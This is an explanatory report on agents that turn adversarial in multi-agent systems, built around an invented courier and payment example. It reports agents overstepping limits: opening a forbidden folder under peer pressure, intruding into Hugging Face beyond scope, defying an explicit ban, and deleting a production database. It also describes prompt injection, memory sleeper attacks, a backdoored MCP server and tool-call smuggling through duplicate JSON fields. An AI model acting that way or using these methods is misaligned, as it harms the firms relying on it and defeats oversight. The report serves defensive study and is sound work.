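# When a trusted agent turns adversarial: threats and layered defences in multi-agent systems

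## What it means to trust another agent

An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that plans and acts by calling tools and sending messages. It works for a principal, the person or organisation whose aims it serves. Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent keeps state over many turns and changes things outside itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines this difference formally. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass each other data, requests and permissions.

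Sometimes one company runs all the agents in a system. In other systems, a firm's agent takes quotes, files and bills from a counterpart (the other agent in an exchange) that the firm neither built nor operates. Much of computer security aims to keep strangers out of such exchanges. It is harder to defend against a counterpart that has done honest work for months, holds valid credentials, and then starts to act against the people who rely on it.

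### How agents exchange work

The Agentic AI Foundation, under Linux Foundation governance, now hosts two open protocols for this traffic. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as a replacement for the custom integrations that each new data source previously required.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application around the model. It holds the whole conversation, enforces security policy and controls which connections are allowed. The host creates a client for each outside service, and each client connects to exactly one server. The server offers tools (functions the model can execute), resources (data to read) and prompts (message templates). Suppose a model needs the address on an order. The host sends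 the request through the right client, the server looks up the order, and the host adds the answer to the model's context. The protocol is designed so that the server receives only what it needs for that request and cannot read the rest of the conversation or access other servers.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), Google published the protocol in April 2025, and version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026. The guide explains that an agent uses a tool through MCP and delegates work to another agent through A2A. Many agents do both, accepting a job over A2A and calling MCP servers to complete it.

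An A2A exchange starts when the client, the agent that wants something done, fetches the server's Agent Card. This is a JSON file at a fixed web address that lists the server agent's skills, its endpoints and how to log in. The client obtains credentials separately and attaches them to its requests. It then sends a message, and the server, the agent that will do the work, either replies at once or opens a task with its own identifier. The task moves through defined states. It can be submitted, working, or paused for more input or authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Its output, a document or structured data, is called an artifact. To follow progress, the client can poll, hold a connection open, or register a webhook, a web address where the server posts updates.

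One goal of the A2A specification is for agents to cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. This makes commercial sense, since few firms would show a customer the inner workings of their software. It also leaves the customer with little evidence of whether those workings have changed.

### A buying agent, a courier and a payment agent

In an invented example, a company sells goods from a warehouse and runs two agents, a buying agent and a payment agent. The buying agent arranges deliveries. It reads the order database through an MCP server, books collections over A2A, and can ask the payment agent to pay a bill. Only the payment agent can move money, and it takes requests only from inside the company. A third agent belongs to a courier firm. It is allowed to quote prices, report on deliveries and submit invoices, but it has no login to the company's database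 and no direct route to the payment agent.

On an ordinary day, the buying agent opens a task to move two pallets from the warehouse to a customer in the next city. The courier's agent pauses the task for input and quotes €180. The buying agent accepts, the task resumes, and the company's webhook receives updates as the van moves. After the drop-off, the courier's agent returns an artifact with the signed delivery note and an invoice for €180. The buying agent compares the invoice with the quote and asks the payment agent to pay. The payment agent sends the money to the bank account it has on file. Several hundred deliveries have gone this way without a fault, and the staff who used to read every invoice have stopped doing so.

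Money is the obvious thing to lose, but the order database also holds customers' names and addresses and the rates that rival couriers charge. The payment agent's trust in the buying agent is also valuable, because whoever steers the buying agent can get bills paid. The buying agent also has a limited budget of time and model calls that every other delivery depends on.

### Three things called trust

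Saying that the buying agent trusts the courier's agent could mean that the buying agent knows who the courier's agent is (authentication), has settled what it may do (authorisation), or expects it to behave well. The tools for these are quite different, and there are hardly any for the last.

Under A2A 1.0, the courier firm can authenticate its Agent Card by signing it. The signing software first puts the card in a canonical form, with fixed field order and spacing, so that the same content always gives the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with the firm's private key. The buying agent checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if the content has changed. This defeats "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the endpoint address, provided that the buying agent gets the public key from a source it already has reason to rely on. The signature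 protects only the card, and Ghumare stresses in the second part of his guide that whether to give work to the organisation behind the key is a separate decision.

Authorisation determines what a known agent may do, which often depends on its current task. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the open-source agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, frames it as what an agent may do right now, for one specific piece of work. A2A 1.0 requires an authorisation check on every operation. A client that lists tasks gets back only those it may see, and the server must check access before it runs any query that could reveal whether a task exists. The protocol does not prescribe the access policy. As the vendor post *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out, only a server's operator knows which skills and data each caller should have.

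In the courier example, A2A's access rules mostly protect the courier firm from its customers, because the courier's agent is the server and the buying agent is its client. The buying company gets some protection at its webhook, where it can check the secret attached to each update and confirm that it opened the task. But these checks don't determine what the buying agent should do in response to a reply. The courier's agent has no permission to issue a payment to itself, but it doesn't need that permission if its invoices reliably lead the buying agent to request payment.

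The remaining part of trust is the expectation that the courier's agent will go on quoting fairly and billing for what it delivered. The evidence for this is its record of several hundred clean deliveries, which covers only past conduct. Neither a signed card nor an access check shows when that conduct changes. Snyk, a software security company, phrases the missing question in its training lesson *Rogue agents* as "is this agent still being the thing we authorized?" The lesson separates identity attestation, which confirms that an agent is the one it claims to be, from behavioural attestation, a periodic check that it still works within its declared scope. Behavioural attestation depends on machine-readable statements of what an agent should be doing, enforced while it runs. According to the lesson, this practice is still emerging, and most teams have never written such a statement for any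 system.

### The turned agent

A turned agent is one that others trusted for good reason and that now acts against them, whatever the cause (a poisoned input, a bad update, a decision by the firm that runs it). It keeps its identity and permissions, but others can no longer rely on it to behave well.

Suppose the courier's agent turns adversarial. Its private key is the same, so its card still verifies, and its updates still reach the webhook with the right secret and task identifier. If it sends an invoice for €240 against a quote of €180, or a false notice that the courier has changed banks, the message carries the same proofs of origin as its earlier honest invoices. The cryptography still works, but it only shows who sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, not whether its contents are honest.

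Snyk's lesson describes a fictional case inside a single enterprise. An agent named Indexer reads documents from approved repositories and maintains a search index. It works flawlessly for months, other agents come to depend on it, and people rarely look at its logs. Then Indexer reads a poisoned document, worded like an ordinary internal memo, that changes how it interprets its task. It follows links to documents outside the approved set and starts scoring documents by how often people open them. Security advisories, which few people open, drop out of the search results, and a compliance review then misses a known vulnerability. Investigators find that the agent was authenticated and its tools were approved, and they find no policy violation.

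Snyk's example only partly supports its conclusion that rogue agents emerge when behaviour breaks down and not when access controls fail. Indexer could read the wider document store only because somebody had given it broader permissions than its job needed, and narrower permissions would have blocked the first stage. They would not have stopped Indexer from scoring badly, because scoring was its job. Narrow permissions therefore limit the harm a turned agent can do, but it can always do some harm within its job. Chu makes a similar point about agents in general, that damage can come from a combination of individually authorised actions.

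Three other sources of trouble can look like a turned agent from a distance, and they call for different remedies.

| Sender of the harmful message | Authentication | Permissions | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, with no relationship to the company | Fails | None | Hostile |
| Impostor, posing as the courier's agent | Fails, unless the impostor has stolen a genuine key | Borrowed from the real agent | Hostile |
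| Honest agent that makes a mistake | Passes | Its own | Well-meant, but wrong |
| Turned agent | Passes | Its own | Works against those who trust it |

To the company, the impostor with a stolen key looks exactly like a courier's agent that has turned, but the two problems need different repairs. If a thief has the key, the courier firm can replace it, and the original agent is as sound as ever. Replacing the key doesn't help if the agent itself has turned, because the same agent receives the new key.

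Honest mistakes are harder to distinguish from adversarial behaviour. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital left one server running old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes through trades that were all technically valid. This was a mistake, since nothing in the program was working against Knight, although Snyk offers it as a real-world analogue of a rogue agent. A mistake can therefore cost as much as an attack. The difference may show over many messages. A careless agent's errors often fall in both directions and stop once somebody corrects them, while a turned agent's errors tend to favour one side and may take a new form after a check catches them. A consistent bug can look biased too, so a single €240 invoice is weak evidence either way, but the company can refuse to pay it without knowing the cause.

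### What the company can and cannot see

The company sees everything that crosses its boundary: the courier's card, every message and invoice, the state of each task and the time of each update. It can see much more of its own agents. The MCP host holds the buying agent's full conversation, and the company can inspect the payment agent's instructions, memory and tool calls at any time. If the payment agent turned adversarial, investigators could examine the whole agent.

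They can observe the courier's agent only from the outside. They do not know which model it runs on, what is in its memory, which tools it called before it wrote the invoice, or whether last night's update replaced half of it. They also cannot see whether other customers have started to receive odd invoices, which might be the best clue.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, argue that this lack of visibility is inherent in work between organisations. Each firm keeps its own logs under its own rules, privacy law and contracts prevent wholesale sharing, and no common authority vouches for everyone. They add that language models make data harder to trace. Conventional software can attach a label to a piece of data and follow it through a program, but a model blends all its inputs together, so the label is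 lost. If the courier's agent plants a false statement and the buying agent acts on it later, the company may struggle to trace the action back to the statement.

Their position paper argues from plausible attacks and does not measure how often tracing fails. It probably overstates the problem at the boundary, where the company can record what went in and what came out. A2A gives each task an identifier and can group related tasks under a shared context, and Ghumare advises developers to key their traces to both. He also concedes that a single request may pass through an A2A agent, a gateway and several MCP servers, each with its own instrumentation. The company can therefore establish that a false invoice came from the courier's agent under a particular task, but only the courier firm can find out why the agent sent it.

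### The OWASP names for these risks

Security teams have a shared vocabulary for much of this. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community whose lists of top risks have long been a baseline for software security. In December 2025 it released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, according to OWASP (2025). Each entry has a code beginning with ASI, and three apply most directly to a trusted agent that turns adversarial. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* gives useful short definitions of the entries, and members of Microsoft's red team helped review the list.

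Rogue agents (ASI10) are agents that do harm beyond their intended scope because they have drifted or been compromised. The courier's agent fits this category once it turns adversarial. The category is wider than turned agents because it also includes agents that nobody had good reason to trust beforehand.

Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) means exploiting delegated trust, inherited credentials or chains of roles to gain access or trigger actions that the abuser has no right to. In the example, the abuse passes from the courier's agent through the buying agent to the payment agent.

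Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) fits a turned agent less well. Microsoft's definition covers messages that an attacker can spoof, intercept or manipulate because authentication or integrity checks are weak, but a turned agent can attack without those weaknesses. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* also includes a lack of semantic validation, meaning that nobody checks whether the content of a message makes sense. Under that definition, ASI07 also covers the €240 invoice, which a company will miss if it addresses ASI07 with only encryption and signatures.

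The OWASP list records expert judgement about which risks matter, not how often they occur. In the project leaders' announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario attach named incidents to six of the ten entries. They give none for identity and privilege abuse or for insecure inter-agent communication. Their example for rogue agents is the "Replit meltdown", in which a coding agent deleted its own user's production database, and no other firm's agent was involved. There is also little research on threats of this kind between agents. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of an agent system they concern and by how quickly the threat unfolds. Only 9 of the 144 placements were for threats that build up across sessions or lie dormant and that concern coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem or governance. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact count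 is uncertain, but a courier's agent that turns adversarial after months of good service falls in or near this little-studied area.

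## How a trusted agent comes to turn

The courier's agent might start to cheat because somebody fed it hostile text, an update replaced its software, the courier firm planned a fraud from the start, or the agent's behaviour changed with its circumstances. The buying company might see the same €240 invoice in every case. But each cause leaves different things intact, which affects what the company can notice and whether the courier firm will help fix the problem.

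| Route | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking by content | The text in the agent's context or memory | Code, keys, permissions, the operator's intentions |
| Replacement by an update | Code, model or standing instructions | Name, address and usually keys |
| Betrayal by the operator | What the operator uses the agent for | Everything technical, until the first hostile message |
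| Change without an attacker | The agent's situation, such as a blocked task or the behaviour of its peers | Code, keys, permissions, the operator's intentions |

### Hijacking by what the agent reads

A language model receives its instructions and the data it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by putting an instruction into something the model should treat as data, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it. Suppose a fraudster books a delivery with the courier firm and writes in the notes field that all invoices to the buying company must carry a new bank account number. The courier's agent reads the note while planning the day's routes and puts the fraudster's account number on its next invoice to the company, even though nobody at the courier firm has done anything wrong.

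Many agents keep notes between requests, so an injected instruction can survive in them and do damage later. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, call this delayed version a Sleeper Attack and divide it into a planting stage and a trigger stage. In the planting stage, the agent meets the hostile text while handling request t. When the request ends, the agent updates its stored state, s(t+1) = f(s(t), h(t)), where s(t) is the old state and h(t) is the history of the request. The hostile text is part of h(t), so it can pass into s(t+1). No harm has happened yet, so U(h(t)) = 0, where U is 1 when the attacker reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. In the trigger stage, k requests later, the agent draws on its stored state to answer a harmless request and carries out the attack, so U(h(t+k)) = 1.

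In their example, a web page contains a hidden instruction for the agent. The next time the agent uses its email tool, it is to look up the user's balance on Venmo, a payment app, and send the balance to the attacker. The user who later asks for an email has no reason to suspect anything. A filter that inspects only what arrives during that later request also misses the instruction, because it came in earlier.

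Li and colleagues built 1,896 test cases with simulated tools and ran them on seven models. The planted text took three forms. A dormant instruction has no effect until the agent gets a certain kind of task. An eliciting instruction makes the agent ask its user for a missing detail before it acts. A false fact corrupts information that the agent will later use for the user's actual task. The text could persist in the conversation history, in a memory store, or in a skill, which is a written procedure that the agent reuses for similar tasks. The table shows the attacks' average success rate across the seven models, with attacks inside a single request for comparison.

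| Planted text | Single request | Conversation history | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Eliciting instruction | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

A model that resists an attack at first may therefore still fall for it later. With false facts, GPT-5.4 failed in 0.7% of cases within a single request and in 63.3% when the fact was stored in a skill. False facts work so well because the agent doesn't have to accept an instruction from the attacker. Its user asks for the action, and the stored fact misdirects it. In one simulated case, the user asked a model to remove a discontinued product from a shop, and the model deleted the product whose number the attacker had planted. The company's buying agent could make the same mistake if it stored a false account number for the courier and an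 employee later told it to pay the bill.

Meanwhile, the agent often keeps doing its ordinary work. Six of the seven models still completed more than 60% of their users' tasks under attack. In another simulated case, a user asked for nearby coffee shops. The agent first asked for the names of a private code repository and a collaborator, an odd question that was the only sign of the attack the user could have seen. It then gave the collaborator access to the repository and listed the coffee shops.

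Starting a new conversation did not reliably stop an attack. When Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a dormant instruction to memory but the attack had failed, Li and colleagues gave the model another harmless request in a new session. This raised the success rate among all cases with a successful save from 41.0% to 85.6%, without any new hostile text. Delay weakened attacks that relied on false facts, but how much depended on where the facts were stored. Over 20 interactions, the success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% for false facts in the conversation history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% for those in skills. The best of three defences, a monitor that checked incoming text and blocked unsafe writes to memory and skills, roughly halved the success rate on four models, from 31.8% to 16.4%.

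These figures are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often a real attacker would succeed. The researchers first developed the attack templates on separate cases and made sure the agent encountered the hostile text, and none of the seven models is newer than March 2026. The attacks did also work in OpenCode, an agent framework with working file, database and web tools, where about 40% succeeded on each of two models. Two other benchmarks found similar weaknesses. *MemSecBench* (2026) found that every combination of agent software and model it tested was susceptible to memory attacks. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that poisoned memory worked against most of the twelve models it tested, though Claude Opus 4.6 was a clear exception. It also found that agents rarely examine stored knowledge as carefully as new input.

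### What remained after an attack on 80 agents

A longer and messier experiment shows how hostile text can remain in a system after the attack that introduced it has ended. Emergence AI, a New York start-up, ran eight simulated towns with ten agents each, most of them for 16 days. It released the results in September 2026 as Emergence World 2 (Barkley, 2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*). The agents could talk, vote, run code and transfer a local currency. From the fourth day, the researchers sent them phishing messages in three waves. The first wave contained a link from an unknown sender, the second a link that seemed to come from a resident, and the third the harmful code itself.

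Inc. Russia reports that agents in all seven towns that survived long enough to face the attack recognised it and warned their neighbours. The town that ran on Grok had already died out. Some agents later used the attacker's material anyway. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes an agent in the Gemini town that correctly identified the attack within minutes and later copied the attacker's style to trick other residents out of money. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation.

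About 46 hours after the campaign ended, an agent in the Gemini town tried to open the attacker's link again. Techno-Science says the agents had remembered the address. According to Qubit's fuller account, the agent found it in an old message, and the page was already offline. The episode is therefore better evidence for deleting old messages than for the dangers of agent memory. No town removed the traces of the attack.

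Corrections also had limited effect. On the tenth day, the researchers circulated a false memo about a plan to shut the towns down. An agent in the DeepSeek town published a refutation within 2 hours and 45 minutes. Over the next five days, agents there still treated the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had published the refutation.

Emergence ran each town only once, so nobody can derive rates from these episodes. The company also sells business services built on the remedy it recommends, which is to put controls around agents rather than rely on their judgement. Qubit adds that the data are public and can be checked.

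The evidence for hijacking outside experiments is uneven. Li and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by Oleksii Starov of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, about prompt injection on live web pages. Li and colleagues' own delayed attacks, like those in *AgentCanary* and *MemSecBench*, took place in test environments.

If hostile text has hijacked the courier's agent, the buying company may notice that only one detail has changed, such as the account number, while routes and prices look normal. Because the courier firm itself is honest, a phone call to someone there, on a number the agent did not supply, would probably expose the fraud.

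### Replacement by an update

An update can turn an agent adversarial without any hostile text. The buying company approved the courier's agent based on how it behaved at the time, but the courier firm can replace the software behind the same address overnight. Unit 42 lists this "rug pull" among the threats to both MCP and A2A. A trusted agent can turn malicious by changing its Agent Card or its internal logic. If only the logic changes, the old signed card still verifies.

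The best-documented case involves a tool, not an agent. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. Developers installed it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Koi counted 15 versions that worked only as described. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address controlled by the tool's developer. Those emails could include invoices, password resets and internal memos.

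An assistant using the tool had no sign of trouble, because the emails it asked to send were sent. Users could have found the extra recipient in their mail logs, or the extra line of code by comparing the new version with the old one. Koi says its scanner flagged the package because the package's behaviour had changed. When Koi contacted the developer, he did not reply and deleted the package from npm. That stopped new installations, but every copy already installed kept forwarding mail.

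Nobody knows how much mail the developer collected. Koi offers a guess of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that a fifth were in active use, at about 300 organisations each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports just over 1,643 downloads in total, some of which may have been clean versions or repeat installations by the same user.

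The case is also weaker evidence about long-earned trust than Koi suggests. Koi writes of tools that stay legitimate for months before they turn, but ThaiCERT dates the first upload of postmark-mcp to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. Users who took the fifteen clean versions as a track record had much less evidence than they thought, because a developer can publish that many in an afternoon. The buying company would make the same mistake if it counted the courier's deliveries without asking how much money was at stake in each.

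The company can keep the version it has examined of any software it installs itself, such as the MCP server in front of its order database, and inspect a new version before switching. It can't do this with the courier's agent, which runs on the courier firm's computers. The company might notice invoices in a new layout, faster or slower replies, or questions the agent never used to ask. Harmless updates have the same effects, so these signs justify little more than a closer look at the next few invoices. If the courier firm did not intend the change, it can go back to the old version once somebody tells it.

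### Betrayal by an operator

An operator can also run an honest agent for months to cheat once. The agent does not have to change until the day of the fraud, and the change may be only one new line in its instructions.

Suppose the courier firm makes €20 on each delivery and expects to carry 300 more for the company, so that honest service is worth €6,000 to it. A false invoice that the payment agent would pay without question might bring in €10,000, so cheating pays unless the firm expects to lose the €4,000 difference in court or in other customers' business. A firm that is about to close, or was set up only to commit the fraud, has hardly any future business to lose. The firm's clean record even helps the fraud, because it led the company's staff to stop reading invoices. A trust score (a number computed from an agent's past conduct) would be highest just before the betrayal.

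Experiments have tested parts of this plan. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a team of three agents, one of them malicious, answers questions through two rounds of debate. During earlier tasks, the malicious agent tries to plant a poisoned record in memory. In a later task, it triggers the record if the system retrieves it. The study compares this with an older attack in which the malicious agent argues for a wrong answer during the debate. The planted record reaches the team through its own shared work, so the attack is closer to a betrayal than an instruction hidden on a web page would be. But only answers to test questions are at stake, and the study has no equivalent of a firm weighing future business against a single large theft.

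Unit 42 warns that a malicious agent can build false trust and adapt its approach over several exchanges. It demonstrated this technique, agent session smuggling, within single sessions and had not seen it used in the wild.

The developer of postmark-mcp may have planned his betrayal. Postmark, whose name the package used, says that a malicious actor created it to impersonate the company, built trust over 15 versions and then added the backdoor. Koi leaves the motive open and wonders whether the developer ran into money trouble or accepted somebody's offer. The backdoor came two days after the first upload, which fits a plan better than a change of heart but doesn't prove one. Anyone could have caught the impersonation from the first version by asking Postmark, which had not published its MCP server on npm. A courier firm that trades under its own name gives no such early warning. There seems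 to be no documented case of a firm whose agent dealt honestly with another firm's agent for months and then defrauded that firm.

The agent behaves honestly until the fraud, so the company can find no warning signs in its earlier conduct and has to look at the request itself. An unusually large invoice, a sudden deadline or a change to a detail that has never changed before, such as the bank account, deserves a check however good the agent's record is. Phoning the courier firm would expose a hijacking, but it does not help here because the firm will confirm the false invoice.

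### A change in conduct without an attacker

An agent can also start breaking rules it has always followed, even though nobody has tampered with it or wants it to break them. This can happen when a rule keeps the agent from completing its task, especially if other agents have started to ignore the rule.

*AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (Laurmaa) describes an experiment at the security company Check Point. The researchers asked an agent to finish a report but told it not to open a folder that held a file it needed. To follow the rule, the agent had to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a shared board of updates that the researchers had scripted for ten fictional teammates. They tested only one model, which Laurmaa does not name.

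Pressure from teammates made the agent less likely to open the restricted folder. Without pressure, it opened the folder in 33% of runs. The rate was 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 17% when a teammate that had helped earlier asked for a favour in return.

Watching teammates change their behaviour had the opposite effect. In these runs, teammates first agreed to respect the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to join them. A single reversal raised the rate from 33% to 48%. In the main experiment, which had its own baseline, the rate was 44% with no reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight.

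Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like new information, while an argument is easy to recognise as pressure. The agent's few explanations fit this reading. In more than 400 violations after at least one reversal, it never cited a teammate as its reason. It gave no reason in about 90% of them, and in the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. A reasonable person might also believe such a message if eight colleagues who had refused to open a folder then opened it. The experiment may therefore have measured poor inference from others' behaviour as much as a wish to conform. The researchers had also tuned the scenario so that the agent began close to undecided, and an agent that almost never breaks a rule might be much harder to sway.

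A real incident in July 2026 had some of the same features. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which draws on reports by OpenAI and by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion, which lasted several days. In one message that OpenAI later published, an agent noted that the step was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it". Laurmaa treats this as a hint of peer influence, not proof.

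The incident shows that agents can do serious harm to an outside company without an attacker behind them. It differs considerably from the courier example because OpenAI had given these agents a hacking task, and Hugging Face had never relied on them. OpenAI had trusted the limits it set for the agents, and those limits failed.

Emergence's towns suggest that the agents around an agent can also improve its behaviour. According to Inc. Russia, some agents that committed dozens or even hundreds of harmful or unwanted acts a day among copies of the same model almost stopped when they lived among agents running on other models. In the Claude town, the agents decided to contact people outside the simulation, though nobody had assigned them to do so. They kept pursuing this aim through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. Both findings come from single runs.

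The courier's agent could drift in this way if the courier firm connected it to a dozen subcontractors' agents and several of them began to charge for waiting time that never happened. Neither firm would have told it to pad its bills. The buying company could ask the agent about the new charge on its invoice, but Check Point's results suggest that the answer might not mention the other agents. A better clue would be the same charge appearing on invoices from several couriers within a few days, which the company can only spot by comparing them.

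## Malformed and manipulative messages, and input validation

Most of the harm the courier's agent can do to the company starts with a message. A malformed message breaks the agreed format, for example by stopping halfway or giving the same field twice. An out-of-bounds message follows the format but contains a value that is impossible, such as a delivery of minus two pallets, or one that the sender has no authority to set, such as a price above the quote. A manipulative message contains text that works as an instruction to the model that reads it.

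Ordinary code can catch nearly all malformed messages and most out-of-bounds ones. It can't reliably recognise manipulative text, so the company has to limit the effects of such text.

### One delivery update and seven checks

Suppose the courier's agent has delivered the two pallets and sends the update below to the company's webhook in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values.

```json
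{
  "task_id": "T-4471",
  "status": "delivered",
  "delivered_at": "2026-10-05T14:20:00Z",
  "pallets": 2,
  "amount_due_cents": 18000,
  "note": "Left at bay 3, signed for by reception."
}
```

The company's software runs seven checks before any agent acts on the update. The table shows altered versions of the update, and each version that gets past one check fails the next.

| Check | An update it stops | An update it lets through |
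|---|---|---|
| Size limit | The note is 40 megabytes long | The update is short but breaks off halfway |
| Parsing | The update breaks off halfway | The update is complete but gives two amounts, €180 and €240 |
| Canonical form | The update gives two amounts | The update has an extra field, `new_bank_account` |
| Schema | The update has an extra field | The update lists 2,000 pallets |
| Value ranges | The update lists 2,000 pallets | The update asks €240 for two pallets |
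| State of the task | The amount is €240 and the quote was €180 | The amount is right, but the note tells the buying agent to change the courier's bank details |
| Separation of free text | The note about bank details (it stays on file but triggers nothing) | Every field looks right, but the pallets never arrived |

The size limit comes first because every later check has to process the message, which takes time and money. The limit also protects later filters. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) describes an attack on four widely used filters that hides a malicious prompt in a very long input. The filter misses the prompt, but the model behind it still follows it.

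Parsing turns raw text into fields and values. A parser should reject a broken message rather than repair it. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) cut messages off at various points and gave the incomplete messages to six parsers. When the cut fell inside the number 12, a parser from the agent framework LangChain closed the message and returned 1, a value that nobody had sent. The same kind of repair could turn a bill for 18000 cents into one for 180.

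The software then rewrites the update in a canonical form, as signing software does with an Agent Card, and includes each field only once. It rejects any update that can be read in more than one way. All later checks and downstream programs use the rewritten version, and the software keeps the original only in the log.

The schema lists the required fields, their types and the permitted values of `status`. It must also forbid unlisted fields, because JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, allows them by default. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 MCP servers, and every schema accepted unlisted fields.

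A schema can also set simple limits, such as a maximum number of pallets. Other limits need a little code. For example, to check that the delivery time is not in the future, the software must compare it with the current time.

The software then compares the update with the company's own records. The task must be open and belong to this courier, and the pallets and the amount must match the booking. This check stops the €240 bill. The higher price may have an honest explanation, such as a two-hour wait at a locked gate, so the software should send a mismatch to a person rather than discard it.

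Finally, the software files the note where staff can read it. No program that can make payments, make bookings or change a supplier's details takes the note as input. The last update in the table still gets through because its only fault is that it is false. To detect that, the company needs evidence from another source, such as a call from the customer.

### When two programs read one message differently

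Leaving out the canonical form creates a serious vulnerability. The JSON standard only recommends that each field name appear once, so when a name is repeated, some parsers keep the first copy and others keep the last.

Suppose `amount_due_cents` appears twice in the update, first as 18000 and then as 24000. The company's checking program keeps the first copy, finds that €180 matches the quote, and forwards the original message to the payment program, which keeps the last copy and prepares a payment of €240. Both programs work as documented, and the checking program logs an approved bill for €180.

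Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz call the equivalent attack on an agent's tool calls "tool-call smuggling". They built one on a benchmark in which an agent manages airline bookings. A user asks the agent to cancel a reservation. An attacker who controls a gateway along the route rewrites the agent's request so that it contains two reservation numbers, another customer's under `reservation_id` and the user's own under `Reservation_ID`. The checking program ignores capitalisation and keeps the last match, so it checks the user's own reservation and approves the request. The program that carries out the request reads only the field named exactly `reservation_id`. It cancels the other customer's reservation, refunds $1,203, and leaves a log that names only the approved cancellation.

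The attack needs two parsers that read the same message differently, and such pairs are easy to find. The researchers gave 22 messages with repeated or disguised field names to parsers in current use. Of the 55 possible pairs, 43 disagreed on at least one message. Fixing parsers one at a time can replace one disagreement with another. MCP's official software kit for the Go language once ignored capitalisation in field names. Its maintainers switched to another parser, but that one ignored an invisible null character at the end of a name.

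Several obvious defences failed. A schema check does little, because the message is valid as the checking program reads it. In one pairing of programs, 361 of 7,412 crafted messages led to the attacker's action with no defence, and 352 still did with strict schema validation. Comparing the results of two parsers works only if those two parsers interpret the crafted message differently. Parsing the message once and then forwarding the original fails because the next program parses it again.

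None of the attacks got through when the software parsed each message once, kept only the fields in the approved schema, and gave the same result to the checking program and the acting program. If the two programs run on different machines, the checking program has to send this result, the canonical form, with a cryptographic seal so that nobody can alter it on the way. The same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks, so the defence still needs independent testing.

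The researchers' attacker usually had to control a gateway because language models don't write the necessary tricks into a tool call. None of the ten models they tested did so where they could see the raw text. A dishonest courier firm doesn't need a gateway, since it writes its own messages and can repeat any field. If the firm is honest but hostile text has hijacked its agent, the firm's software will probably still write clean JSON around whatever the model produces.

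Free text is the exception. When the researchers asked models to copy a settings object into a text field, the models kept its repeated field name in 81 of 86 calls. If a program at the company later parses that text as JSON, the vulnerability returns, so any text that will be parsed this way has to go through the same checks as the message around it.

### What a schema cannot settle

Even when every program reads the update the same way, the two firms may mean different things by it. The courier firm might count pallets as `delivered` once they reach its depot in the customer's city, while the company means that the customer has signed for them. One firm might include tax in the amount due and the other might not. A schema can fix the permitted words and the type of a number, but it can't make both firms use them the same way.

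*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 agent protocols and finds that most support message formats well but shared meaning poorly. It notes that MCP and A2A ensure messages are well formed but don't determine whether two agents interpret a request in the same way. But it credits A2A with explicit support for clarification and shared context, and partial support for verification. Verification matters most to a company facing an agent that has turned adversarial. The paper proposes that software check units, ranges, identities and times, along with the conditions that must hold before and after each step. The value and task checks described above cover some of these.

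*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) proposes that two agents first agree on a shared set of definitions. The receiver then asks the sender about any field it can't match to those definitions. For instance, if a request gives the destination as "New York", the receiver asks which airport the sender means.

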